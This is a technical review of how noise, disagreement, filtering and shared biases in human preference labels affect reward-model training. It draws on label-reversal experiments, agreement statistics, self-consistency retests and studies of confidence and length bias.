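Human preference data probably have an error rate above 10%, the range in which the classifier does better. An "error" in this simulation means choosing the response that the simulated population likes less, so the error rate is one minus the accuracy ceiling. Agreement rates of 63% and 73% correspond to error rates somewhere between 16% and 37%.

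But best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores, and the classifier estimates how often a response beats its usual competitors, which is the Borda count again, not p. Suppose that the wedding note has a score of 1.39 and the page a score of 0, so that p = 0.8, and that half of their competitors score 3 and the other half −3. The note wins 58% of its comparisons and the page 50%. The classifier's scores then differ by 0.31, which ranks the two correctly but, if read as log-odds, puts p at only 0.58. A developer who only wants the best of 500 candidates can ignore this error, but the experiment gives no reason to prefer the classifier for estimating p.

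### Comparing answers to different prompts

Sun and colleagues also had the simulated annotators compare responses to different prompts. An annotator's accuracy depends on the annotator's reliability, β, multiplied by the difference in value between the responses. If the values of responses to one prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation s, 67.5% of labels are correct when βs = 1, and 77.8% when βs = 2. Doubling the standard deviation therefore improves the labels as much as doubling the annotator's reliability. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in value than responses to the same prompt, and the researchers prove that, under fairly general conditions, comparing them yields at least as many correct labels on average.

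In the experiments, comparing responses across prompts produced better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt. The benefit was largest when the two responses to a prompt were of similar quality. When the researchers scored ten responses with the golden model and kept the middle two, ordinary training often failed to produce a useful reward model. When they kept the best and the worst instead, the benefit of comparing across prompts mostly disappeared. Randomly chosen responses were about as close in score as the middle two, so pairs this similar may be typical.

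This finding could easily depend on the annotators being simulated. A golden reward model scores every response, so it can compare a wedding note with a chocolate cake recipe by subtracting one score from the other, just as it compares two notes. A person would have to decide whether the note answers its prompt better than the recipe answers its own, which is a stranger question and might produce more mistakes. The simulation assumes the same β for both kinds of comparison.

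### Reversing labels in a human dataset

Another approach starts from human labels and corrupts them by a known amount, so the change in p is known even though the original p is not. Wu (2026) used this approach in *Aligning to Illusions*, after an experiment in which annotators seldom noticed that their recorded choice had been switched. Wu made versions of HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training pairs, in which 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels were reversed at random. Wu then trained an 86-million-parameter DeBERTa model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on each version, leaving the test labels unchanged.

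Reversing a share s of the labels changes the probability of a label of 1 from p to

1/2 + (1 − 2s)(p − 1/2).

This is the same formula as for careless annotators with a commitment level η of 1 − 2s. Reversing 10% of labels has the same effect on average as letting 20% of annotators toss a coin, and it lowers the preference probability for the wedding pair from 0.8 to 0.74. As with careless labels, scores should shrink quickly at any s below 50%, while accuracy falls only because the remaining signal is harder to detect.

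Wu found that the reward margin, the average amount by which the preferred response outscores the other on the test pairs, halved when 16.3% of labels were reversed for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, it fell by 17.4 points to chance. Wu describes this as corruption that the usual accuracy check fails to reveal, and a developer who watched only accuracy would probably miss a loss of 0.9 points.

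The margin should shrink, however, because the altered labels are less unanimous. The log-odds fall at least in proportion to η, so an ideal model would lose half its margin by the time 25% of labels were reversed. DeBERTa's figure of 16.3% is consistent with this. Gemma's 32.6% is too high, so its scores were either too large for the altered labels or too small for the original ones. Wu suggests that larger models are more robust, but a margin that remains when the labels no longer justify it could equally be overconfidence. Gemma's figure also comes from a fitted curve, with no measurements between 30% and 50%.

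Many of a model's decisions can change even when its accuracy falls only slightly. With 10% of labels reversed, the DeBERTa model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Since accuracy fell by 0.9 points, about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would presumably occur between any two training runs. With 30% of labels reversed, 20% of the rankings changed.

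The scores also depended more on length as more labels were reversed. The correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 with 30% reversed. With 50% reversed, the rank correlation between length and score was 0.39. So a reward model that has learned nothing about preferences doesn't give random scores, and training a language model against it would push that model in a definite direction.

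HH-RLHF contained noise before Wu added any. Wu cites 63% agreement between the dataset's annotators and Anthropic's researchers, and infers that 10% to 15% of the labels were wrong. This looks too low. If both groups made independent mistakes equally often, 63% agreement would require each to be wrong nearly 25% of the time. Reversing another 16% of the labels, the point at which DeBERTa's margin halved, would then bring the total error rate to about 33%.

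### Reversals on close pairs

Wu also reversed 30% of the labels selectively, on either the pairs with the largest reward margins or those with the smallest. Reversing the large-margin pairs changed 23% of rankings and left the signal mostly intact. Reversing the small-margin pairs changed 40% of rankings, almost as many as reversing half of all labels at random, and nearly destroyed the signal. Wu concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs do the most damage, and that random reversals therefore understate the problem, since people presumably err most on ambiguous pairs.

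This result is hard to reconcile with the population model. Reversing every label leaves the preference probability at 0.5 when people are evenly split on a pair, but changes it from 0.9 to 0.1 when 90% of them agree, so reversals should do the most harm on clear pairs. For the opposite to happen, the labels on small-margin pairs must have been quite informative, and a small margin must have reflected the reward model's uncertainty rather than disagreement among people.

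The targeted test is also much harsher than ordinary confusion, because Wu reversed every label in the selected group, while an annotator who can't tell two responses apart is wrong half the time. Sun and colleagues' annotators were also least reliable on close pairs, but they never did worse than chance. Reversing a whole group of labels is closer to a shared bias, such as preferring the longer response whenever the choice is hard, so the experiment is better evidence about shared bias than about uncertainty.

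### Selecting responses with a damaged reward model

To test whether the damage affects results in practice, Wu ran a best-of-N test on 200 prompts with up to 64 responses each, using the reward model trained on the original labels as the judge. Choosing the best of 64 with a model trained without reversed labels raised the judge's score by 0.335. The gain shrank as more labels were reversed, and at 50% the model's choices were effectively no better than random.

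Here the judge gives the undamaged model an advantage, because both trained on the same labels. The test therefore measures how far each model has drifted from that starting point, including any movement away from the original model's mistakes, rather than how much people would like the selected responses. Wu also reports an "illusion of optimization", in which every damaged model's own scores rose as N increased. This rise would appear for any scoring rule, including a random one, because the best of 64 scores can't be lower than the best of the first 32. That is a good reason not to judge a reward model by its own scores, whatever the quality of its labels.

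Statistical tests can detect the damage. Tests comparing five models trained on damaged labels with five trained on the originals detected damage even at the 10% level, and tests comparing single models detected damage at the 20% level every time. However, a developer would need a set of labels known to be clean, which most don't have.

### Noise in graded labels

Graded labels can be wrong in more ways than binary ones. Afsharrad and colleagues tested their ordinal regression model on two kinds of noise, using HelpSteer2, whose seven grades run from −3 to 3.

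Shifting labels by one grade barely affected accuracy, but this was a mild test. Each label moved up or down with equal probability, so the errors largely cancelled. The test therefore provides little evidence about annotators who all lean the same way, although Afsharrad and colleagues describe the shifts as a systematic error, like that of annotators who overstate their preferences. A shift of one grade also can't reverse a preference. A label of 1 becomes either 0 or 2, so at worst a slight preference turns into a tie.

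The other kind of noise replaced labels with random grades, and it lowered accuracy more. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3% without noise, 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced, 75.7% with half, 72.2% with three quarters and 53.2% with all of them. Afsharrad and colleagues write that performance with a quarter replaced matches the clean baseline, which is true on a second benchmark, RM-Bench (65.5% against 65.4%), but on RewardBench accuracy was nearly four points lower. The runs with shifted labels suggest that a gap of this size could be chance, since they scored 80.8% with three quarters of labels shifted and 84.6% with all of them.

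Replacing a share of labels at random is equivalent to lowering the commitment level η by that share, so these results can be compared with Wu's. The last column shows how much of each model's original lead over chance remained.

| η | How the labels were damaged | Accuracy above chance that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Wu, 10% reversed | 95% |
| 0.75 | Afsharrad and colleagues, 25% replaced | 89% |
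| 0.6 | Wu, 20% reversed | 86% |
| 0.5 | Afsharrad and colleagues, 50% replaced | 75% |
| 0.4 | Wu, 30% reversed | 74% |
| 0.25 | Afsharrad and colleagues, 75% replaced | 65% |

The decline is similar in the two experiments, even though they used different models, test sets and types of label. Wu's models declined slightly less at comparable levels, perhaps because they had 160,800 training pairs and the others had fewer than 9,000. In both experiments, reward models kept about three quarters of their advantage when half or more of the annotators' effort was missing. Reward models seem to tolerate random carelessness, at least when accuracy is the measure.

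### Grades as people might give them

The most important assumption in the experiment by Liu and colleagues is that the labels average out to p. The simulation couldn't test this assumption, because the researchers drew every label from a distribution with the right average. It can test whether finer labels would help if annotators' labels did average out to p.

A rough calculation suggests how much might change with more natural annotators. If people graded the flattened pair with p = 0.67 by their own impression, as in the ordered logit model, with thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, about 21% would answer "better", 34% "slightly better", 22% "tied", 17% "slightly worse" and 6% "worse". On the scale of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, these answers average 0.62, a little below p. Their variance is 0.10, less than half that of a binary label but more than four times the 0.022 of the simulated five-level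 label, which takes only the two grades on either side of p.

Averaging such labels would still give a more accurate estimate than averaging binary labels from the same people, up to about 70 labels. Beyond that, the bias in the five-level labels makes them less accurate than the binary ones. A five-level scale could therefore be worthwhile when data are scarce, even if annotators violate the assumption, but the gains that Liu and colleagues measured are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. The size of the bias here depends on thresholds that we chose for convenience, and only labels from real annotators can show where their thresholds lie.

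## How often annotators agree with each other and with themselves

Outside simulations nobody knows p, but repeated judgements of the same pair give some information about it. The chance that two people agree on a pair depends on how divided the population is, while the chance that one person gives the same answer twice depends on how firm that person's preference is. Researchers have collected far more data on agreement between people than on people's agreement with themselves.

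### Agreement rates in preference datasets

Reported agreement rates do not all measure the same thing. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) quotes two early figures: 76% agreement between people and the existing labels in a dataset of summary comparisons, and 73% agreement between annotators for InstructGPT. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF, Wu cites 63% agreement between annotators and Anthropic's researchers.

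The pairs also differ in difficulty. Shen and colleagues measured how similar the two responses in each pair were and found that HH-RLHF has many more pairs of near-identical responses than UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by a language model. People presumably agree less often when the responses are alike. When Shen and colleagues reversed some training labels at random, the predictions of reward models trained on HH-RLHF also moved towards 0.5 sooner than those of most other models. They take this as a sign that HH-RLHF's labels were noisier to begin with.

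In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked three doctoral students to judge 300 pairs of Chinese responses, with ties allowed. Taken two at a time, the students agreed on 76.7%, 78.7% and 80.0% of the pairs, above the 60% to 75% that the researchers describe as usual. Three students with similar training may have more similar tastes than a crowd. The result also depends on who takes part, since one student agreed with six language-model judges 83% to 90% of the time and another only 74% to 80%.

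MultiPref has a broader pool of 227 annotators. Kaufmann and colleagues describe 10,461 pairs, each annotated by two people with a graduate degree in the subject and two ordinary crowdworkers. About 26% of the answers were ties. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref. This version of Cohen's kappa penalizes each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two grades, so opposite extremes count far more than neighbouring grades.

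*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 for 40,476 pairs. Three to five annotators, from a pool of over 6,400, judged each pair on a six-point scale with no option for a tie.

| Data | People per pair | Ties | Filtering | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues' sample | 3 | Allowed | None | 77% to 80% |
| MultiPref | 4 | Allowed | None | Weighted kappa 0.27 |
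| HelpSteer2, all annotations | 3 to 5 | Equal scores | None | Weighted kappa 0.39 |
| HelpSteer3 | 3 to 5 | Not allowed | Three closest labels, large gaps dropped | Weighted kappa 0.89 |

### What filtering does to the figures

Filtering inflates the agreement among HelpSteer3's annotators, which appears far higher than among MultiPref's. Wang and colleagues kept only the three labels on each pair that agreed most with one another, and dropped the pair if those three lay more than two points apart on a scale from −3 to 3. With five binary votes, keeping the three that agree most would produce perfect agreement even from coin flips, because at least three of any five votes must match.

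The effect is nearly as strong on the six-grade scale. If three people pick grades at random and the developer keeps only the pairs whose three labels lie within two points of each other, about 28% of the pairs remain, and their weighted kappa is 0.83. Wang and colleagues also credit strict recruitment and quality control for their 0.89. These may well have helped, but we can't tell from the figure how much.

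In the HelpSteer2 project, measured agreement varied widely with the procedure. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a kappa for helpfulness ratings of 0.47 at first and 0.71 after at least two people had reviewed each annotation. Zhang and colleagues restored the pairs that the public release excludes for high disagreement, treated the difference between each annotator's two ratings as a preference, and found a kappa of 0.39. Differences are harder to agree on than ratings because subtraction removes the quality the two responses share but keeps the noise in both ratings. In a companion dataset of direct comparisons, kappa was 0.88 after outlying labels were removed.

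Filtering can make sense for training data, but it removes the pairs people disagree on most, so an accuracy ceiling estimated from the remaining pairs is too high for ordinary users.

### What ties and chance do to them

*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a study of research ideas written by language models, reports that two people gave exactly the same answer in 44% of comparisons and opposite answers in 10%. In the remaining 46%, one person chose a winner and the other called a tie, so the agreement rate is 90% if these cases count as agreement and 44% if they don't.

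The same answers can give different agreement rates, depending on how ties are handled. If the annotators had settled every tie with a coin flip, they would have agreed on at most 67% of pairs. If the researchers had discarded every pair with a tie, agreement could have been as high as 81%. Each figure is a valid summary, but only a forced choice gives the agreement rate A that we used to derive limits on the accuracy ceiling.

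Kappa can be low even when annotators almost always agree, if nearly all items get the same label. *PairPref* (2026) reports a check in which one annotator accepted all 200 items and another accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of items, but kappa was 0 because it corrects for the agreement expected by chance given how often each person uses each label, which was also 99.5%. In another check in the same study, agreement of 99.25% gave a kappa of 0.985 because the labels were more evenly mixed. Binary preference labels avoid this problem when the order of the responses is random. Chance agreement is then about 50%, so kappa is about 2A − 1, where A is the agreement rate. An agreement rate of 63% gives a kappa of about 0.26.

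Agreement rates also rise when one side of the comparison is an average. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) warns that a language model can agree better with the mean of two experts than the experts do with each other, because averaging removes some of each expert's quirks. This higher agreement alone doesn't make the model a better judge than the experts.

Annotators' use of the scale may also depend on who manages them. In HelpSteer3, ratings in the three subsets that one company handled peaked near "better" on both sides of the scale, while ratings in the multilingual subset, which another company handled, clustered around the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies trained their annotators differently, though easier prompts could also explain the difference. If training is the reason, "slightly better" doesn't stand for the same probability throughout the dataset.

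### Pairs with opposed judgements

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual annotations behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They called a pair "diverging" if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Annotators had strong preferences on both sides for 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

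These shares depend on the number of annotators. If p is 0.8, three binary labels include both answers 48% of the time, and four do so 59% of the time. One dissenter among four annotators is enough to make a pair diverge, so diverging pairs aren't necessarily close to evenly split.

To find out why people disagreed, the researchers developed a list of ten causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset.

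| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

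Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The wedding pair would fall under length, and perhaps also under an unclear task, since the request doesn't say whether the user wants a message or an explanation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than three quarters of disagreements reflect individual tastes or unclear prompts, and that it is a mistake to treat dissent as noise.

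The taxonomy is weaker evidence for this conclusion than the percentages make it seem. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts without asking the annotators for their reasons. If two responses differ in length, length is a plausible cause, but a careless click would produce the same data. To show that length causes disagreement, we would also need to know how often annotators agree on pairs that differ just as much in length. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other on the full set of causes for a pair, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Still, carelessness is unlikely to explain most of the strong preferences on both sides.

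### How reward models score these pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on both datasets, using either the majority label for each pair or every annotator's label, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. A model that had learned p should show a large difference in reward between the two responses when people agree and a smaller one when they don't. They found that the differences on diverging pairs were similar to those on pairs where people agreed.

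The result was less stark for one model, which was trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 labels to predict helpfulness ratings. It rated one response above the other by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. When annotators diverged, the average lead was 1.22, halfway between the two. But the lead was 1.34 on pairs with strong preferences on both sides, where we would expect a smaller one.

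Bradley-Terry models trained on every label gave less extreme probabilities than those trained on majority labels. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the average probability for the response the model scored higher was 0.67 with all labels and 0.79 with majority labels. Cross-entropy training should produce this difference, because majority labels leave out dissenting votes.

The researchers also tested whether a small lead identifies strongly divided pairs. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random divided pair as more divisive than a random other pair, so guessing scores 0.5. The Bradley-Terry models scored 0.44 to 0.49, and two much larger public reward models scored 0.49 and 0.40, partly because an ordinary tie also produces a small lead. Models that Zhang and colleagues designed to predict a distribution of ratings scored 0.58 to 0.65, which is better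 than guessing but far from reliable.

Language models used as judges also usually pick a winner when annotators disagree. One picked a winner on 74% of the MultiPref pairs that divided annotators and 73% of those they agreed on. Of the 50 prompts that the researchers identified as most divisive in WildBench, a public test of language models, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing. In all 21 cases, WildBench's judge favoured the response that complied.

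### When the same person judges twice

The most direct test of whether annotators agree with themselves comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), an October study of whether people like responses that draw on a chatbot's memories of them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 (68%). They chose the same side 34 of 46 times (73.9%) when their first answer had been "much better", and 17 of 29 times (58.6%) when it had been "slightly better".

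If the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate would run from about 57% to 77%. The interval is probably wider, because the comparisons came from only ten people. The difference between "much" and "slightly" is about 15 points, which chance could easily produce. But it is in the expected direction, and the researchers trusted it enough to use only the "much better" comparisons to train and test their reward model.

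The 68% may also understate how often people would repeat a forced choice. Participants could answer "about the same", and switching from a preference to a tie counted as inconsistent. About 18% of the judgements in the main study were ties. If ties were as common the second time, replacing them with coin flips would have raised consistency to about 77%.

Larger collections of repeated judgements use ratings instead of choices between two responses. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found 683 cases in PRISM where one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. It counts 136 of these (20%) as inconsistent because the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The 20% is probably too low, because the paper also gives an average gap of 23.7 points. Even if the consistent cases differed by 7 points on average, the others would have to differ by about 90. One person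 rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100, and these ratings are very unlikely to reflect a considered view of the greeting.

The paper also examines PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Three pairs of prompts had the same meaning but different wording. In 281 comparisons of the same person's ratings for the two prompts in a pair, 71% were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. Some of the difference may come from the wording rather than a change of mind.

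### Separating changes of mind from differences between people

Suppose a particular person chooses response 1 with probability u on any given day. Averaging u over the population gives p. Two different people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and one person gives the same answer on two separate days with probability u² + (1 − u)². Let S be the second quantity averaged over people and pairs, and A the agreement rate as before. Subtracting one from the other gives

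S − A = 2 × (variance of u between people),

averaged over pairs. The gap between self-consistency and agreement therefore measures lasting differences between people, and the share of disagreement that they account for is (S − A) / (1 − A).

On the wedding pair, two different annotators agree with probability A = 0.68. If 80 out of 100 people always choose the note and the other 20 always choose the page, the probability S that a person agrees with themselves is 1, and lasting differences between people explain all the disagreement. If instead every person chooses the note on four days out of five, S is also 0.68, and lasting differences explain none of the disagreement.

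With an agreement rate of 63%, lasting differences between annotators would explain 14% of disagreement if self-consistency were 68%, and 59% if it were 85%. We can't take either share as an estimate, because self-consistency and agreement must be measured on the same pairs. Combining 68% with InstructGPT's agreement rate of 73% would give a negative variance, which is impossible. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* can't supply the missing agreement rate, because each participant judged responses based on their own memories and nobody else saw the same pairs.

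*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports both kinds of agreement, but for judgments of similarity rather than preference. Annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again with the order reversed. On average, a person's rating changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points. Different people's ratings were at least two points apart in 16% to 22% of comparisons, which alone adds 0.3 to 0.4 points to the average difference between people. Much of the disagreement must therefore have come from lasting differences between people, not from each person's inconsistency. Preferences might behave differently, because similarity is arguably easier to judge consistently.

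How to interpret an annotator's self-agreement depends on whether the order of the responses is reversed the second time. Someone who always picks the response on the left will agree with themselves every time if the order stays the same, and never if it is reversed. The delay between the two judgments also matters, because people who remember their first answer may repeat it, and the formula would then overstate how firm their preferences are.

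### Checking an annotator against an expert

A developer who pays for labels also wants to know whether each annotator is working carefully. Liu, Wang and colleagues treat this as a statistical test on the commitment level, η, which is the fraction of pairs an annotator judges with care. For example, the developer might want to distinguish annotators with η of at least 0.95 from those with η of at most 0.8. The test can wrongly flag a careful annotator or pass a careless one, and the researchers prove a lower bound on the sum of these two error rates.

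The limit applies to every test, even one that uses the true p for each pair. It falls exponentially with the number of pairs inspected, but slowly when most values of p are near 0.5. On an evenly split pair, a careful answer has the same distribution as a coin flip, so inspecting that pair doesn't help tell them apart. This is why three of the four datasets needed 100 to 500 inspected pairs per annotator, while Skywork, where most preferences look clear, needed far fewer.

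Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that an annotator may label about 1,000 pairs a week, so a weekly check would mean redoing much of the work. A developer who could afford that many expert labels could use the experts as annotators instead, but would then need a way to check the experts.

Nobody knows p, so a practical test has less information than the ideal one. Usually a developer counts how often the annotator and an expert agree. If the expert's preferences resemble the population's, the expected agreement rate is 1/2 + η(A − 1/2), where A is the rate at which careful people agree with each other. When A is close to 1/2, the expected rate changes little with η.

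### Checking an annotator against themselves

Slipping repeated pairs into an annotator's work removes the effect of differences in taste between annotators. The table gives our estimates of how many pairs a developer would need to distinguish η = 1 from η = 0.8 with at most a 5% chance of mistaking either value for the other.

| Check | Matching answers at η = 1 | Matching answers at η = 0.8 | Pairs needed |
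|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, careful people agree 63% of the time | 63% | 60.4% | about 3,800 |
| Expert, careful people agree 73% of the time | 73% | 68.4% | about 1,060 |
| Repeats, careful people always consistent | 100% | 90% | 29 |
| Repeats, careful people 90% consistent | 90% | 82% | about 200 |
| Repeats, careful people 68% consistent | 68% | 64.4% | about 1,900 |

Repeats are very worthwhile if careful people nearly always give the same answer. With δ again the probability that a careful annotator guesses, Liu, Wang and colleagues show that repeats have the smaller theoretical error when 1 − δ exceeds a measure of how strongly the annotator's and expert's preferences align. That measure is 2A − 1 for an expert typical of the population. They consider the condition natural because δ should be small.

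The three-day retest makes this less certain. If its participants were fully committed, their consistency of 68% would imply that 1 − δ is only 0.36. This is above the threshold of 0.26 for an agreement rate of 63%, but below the threshold of 0.46 for a rate of 73%. The estimate is rough, and a repeat within the same working week might produce more consistency. A developer would benefit from measuring the consistency of some closely supervised annotators before relying on repeats.

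Consistency is also an incomplete measure of quality, because an annotator who always picks the longer response without reading either would get a perfect score. Liu, Wang and colleagues exclude this case from their theory by assuming that careless answers are coin flips. They study contracts that tie pay to measured consistency, and find that as checks accumulate, a bonus proportional to consistency approaches the ideal outcome faster than a fixed bonus for passing a threshold. But if annotators know about the repeats, the easiest way to earn either bonus is to follow a simple rule, such as picking the longer response.

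Honest annotators can also deviate consistently from the target. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* gives the example of people who interpret "helpful" differently, as informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. Each may answer the same way every time, but to a different question from the one the developer intended. Detecting this requires asking annotators how they interpret the instructions, or comparing how different groups respond across many items.

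### Unstable answers and stable averages

Averages over many judgements can be reliable even when single answers aren't. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people whether an advertisement should appear before a chatbot's response, early in it, late in it or after it. They compared all four positions in 258 conversations, with and without a sponsorship label on the advertisement. The 18,576 judgements work out to one per question for each comparison.

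To test stability, the researchers repeatedly split the conversations into random halves and estimated a score for each position from each half. The agreement between the two sets of scores, called split-half reliability, was 0.975 for overall preference with the label and 0.966 without it. Individual answers were much harder to predict. A language model trained on the judgements matched 51% to 56% of held-out answers across all the questions, with three options for each answer.

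The averages are stable because each half uses 774 comparisons to estimate four scores, but the majorities behind them are moderate. With the label, the scores imply that people who had a preference favoured an advertisement after the response over one before it about 67% of the time.

A reward model needs p for each pair, which is a much more demanding target than four averages. For binary labels with random order, the expected correlation between the vote shares from two separate groups of k people is

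kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ = 2A − 1.

With an agreement rate of 63%, four votes per pair give a reliability of 0.58 and ten give 0.78. Reaching 0.97 would take over 90 votes per pair, or about 38 if the agreement rate were 73%. Preference datasets with three to five votes per pair fall far short of 0.97. Their vote shares are therefore noisy estimates of p, though averages over the whole dataset may be very stable.

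Random halves also share any bias in the pool of annotators. In PluriHarms, annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the rest, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may be an artefact, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing people at random would also reverse some close majorities. But if inconsistent annotators do tend to give lower ratings, collecting more answers from the same pool would make the average more precise without removing that bias.

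## Experiments on whether annotators' errors cancel out

Marginal unbiasedness is the assumption that annotators' labels average out to the population preference probability, p. It fails if annotators share an error. Liu and colleagues support the assumption with Galton's finding that a crowd's guesses of an ox's weight averaged close to the true weight, but experiments on annotators test it more directly.

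### Galton's ox

Visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth paid sixpence to guess an ox's weight after slaughter and dressing, and the best guesses won prizes. Galton analysed the 787 usable cards in *Vox Populi* (1907), which reports a median guess of 1,207 pounds against an actual weight of 1,198. Liu and colleagues quote an average guess of 1,197 pounds, but that figure isn't in the article. Galton gave the mean three weeks later in a letter, *Ballot Box* (1907), after a reader had estimated it from his table.

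In *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, Wallis (2014) checked Galton's papers and found copying errors. The ox's weight and the mean guess were both 1,197 pounds, while the median guess was 1,208, which is 11 pounds too high. The exact match was partly luck, since with guesses this spread out, chance alone would typically move the mean by about 2 pounds. The median's error is harder to attribute to chance, because its standard error is only about 3 pounds. The median of another 787 guesses from the same crowd would probably also have been too high.

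Galton preferred the median because a majority would vote down any other figure as too high or too low. For binary labels, the median is the majority's choice, which is the same at p = 0.51 and p = 0.99, so a reward model needs the mean. The crowd's mean was not guaranteed to be right. A quarter of the guesses were at least 46 pounds below the median and a quarter were at least 28 pounds above it, an asymmetry Galton could not explain.

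The competitors also had advantages that annotators may lack. A reader from Cornwall objected that most were probably butchers, farmers and others who judged cattle for a living. Galton thought there were too many competitors for that, but admitted he had no facts to settle the question. He described the guesses as "uninfluenced by oratory", whereas annotators judge text that may be persuasive.

The ox's weight didn't depend on anyone's guess, but p is defined by people's preferences and would change if they changed their minds. The competition supports averaging as a way to reduce individual errors, but it can't show that crowds lack shared bias. We know this crowd's mean was accurate only because someone weighed the ox.

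### When a shared tendency is an error

If most people like long responses, p is high for long responses, and labels that reflect this taste are correct. A tendency that annotators share biases the labels only if the annotators differ from the population the developer wants to serve, or judge under different conditions from those the developer has in mind. Liu and colleagues define the population as everyone who uses the language, but don't specify how much time these people have to judge or whether they can look anything up.

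Suppose that the page on etiquette confidently states a rule that its writer invented. Of 100 people, 70 would choose the note if they knew this, but 30 of those 70 believe the rule and choose the page, so the labels average 0.4. That is correct if p means people's preference on a first reading, but far too low if p means their preference once they know the facts, which is 0.7. Collecting another 10,000 labels would still give an average of about 0.4.

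### Confident responses

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a response's tone affects judgements of its accuracy. They used hidden instructions to tell language models to answer either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty, and other instructions to make the language simple or complex. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of each response from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the responses sounded. The experiment covered 1,500 responses and 7,200 annotations. Because changing the tone might also change the true number of errors, the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

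Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive responses and smaller for cautious ones. The crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in responses written without special instructions, while the researchers found fewer. More crowdworkers would therefore have made the estimate of this difference more precise, but its direction would still have been wrong.

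Hosking and colleagues knew their hypothesis when they did their own checks, and they acknowledge that the checks were not strictly unbiased. The cautious instructions also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers left refusals out of the main comparison, but report that including them did not change their conclusions much.

Quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness and 0.53 with ratings of complexity. These correlations are weaker evidence of bias than the error counts, because better responses may warrant more confidence.

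Inattention doesn't seem to explain the results. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers included some responses written for a different prompt, and annotators rated these below the other response over 97% of the time. But the annotators also marked these responses as having more factual errors and self-contradictions, which don't depend on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression first and let it influence their answers to specific questions. Annotators can therefore judge every pair carefully and still share a bias.

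### Length, formatting and agreement with the user

*JudgmentBench* (2026) asked people to compare outputs whose quality the researchers had deliberately varied. People chose the higher-quality output 66.9% of the time, about 17 points above chance. About 66% of that lead, or roughly 11 points, was associated with length. But the better outputs were usually longer, so people may have been responding to quality rather than length. Separating the two would require pairs that differ in length but not in quality.

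The researchers also removed each annotator's judgements in turn, and the 66.9% figure stayed between 66.1% and 67.5%, so one unusual annotator can't have produced the result. A bias common to all the annotators is still possible, because it would remain whoever was removed.

The evidence on formatting is thinner. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two annotators judged 30 pairs in which one side used markdown (code for headings, bold text and bullet points). They chose the markdown side in 57% of their 60 verdicts. The margin of error was about 13 points, so the result is compatible with no preference or a fairly strong one. Four of the five language models used as judges chose markdown 17 to 40 points more often than the people did. The paper defines bias as a systematic preference that human readers don't share, so a taste for markdown that all readers shared would not be a bias. Nor would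 it be an error relative to p.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) studied length, structure, jargon and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) using people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. The researchers asked participants to pay close attention to content and formatting, and warned that they would not accept submissions without detailed justifications. These instructions may have made participants more careful, and more aware of formatting, than annotators who only click on a response.

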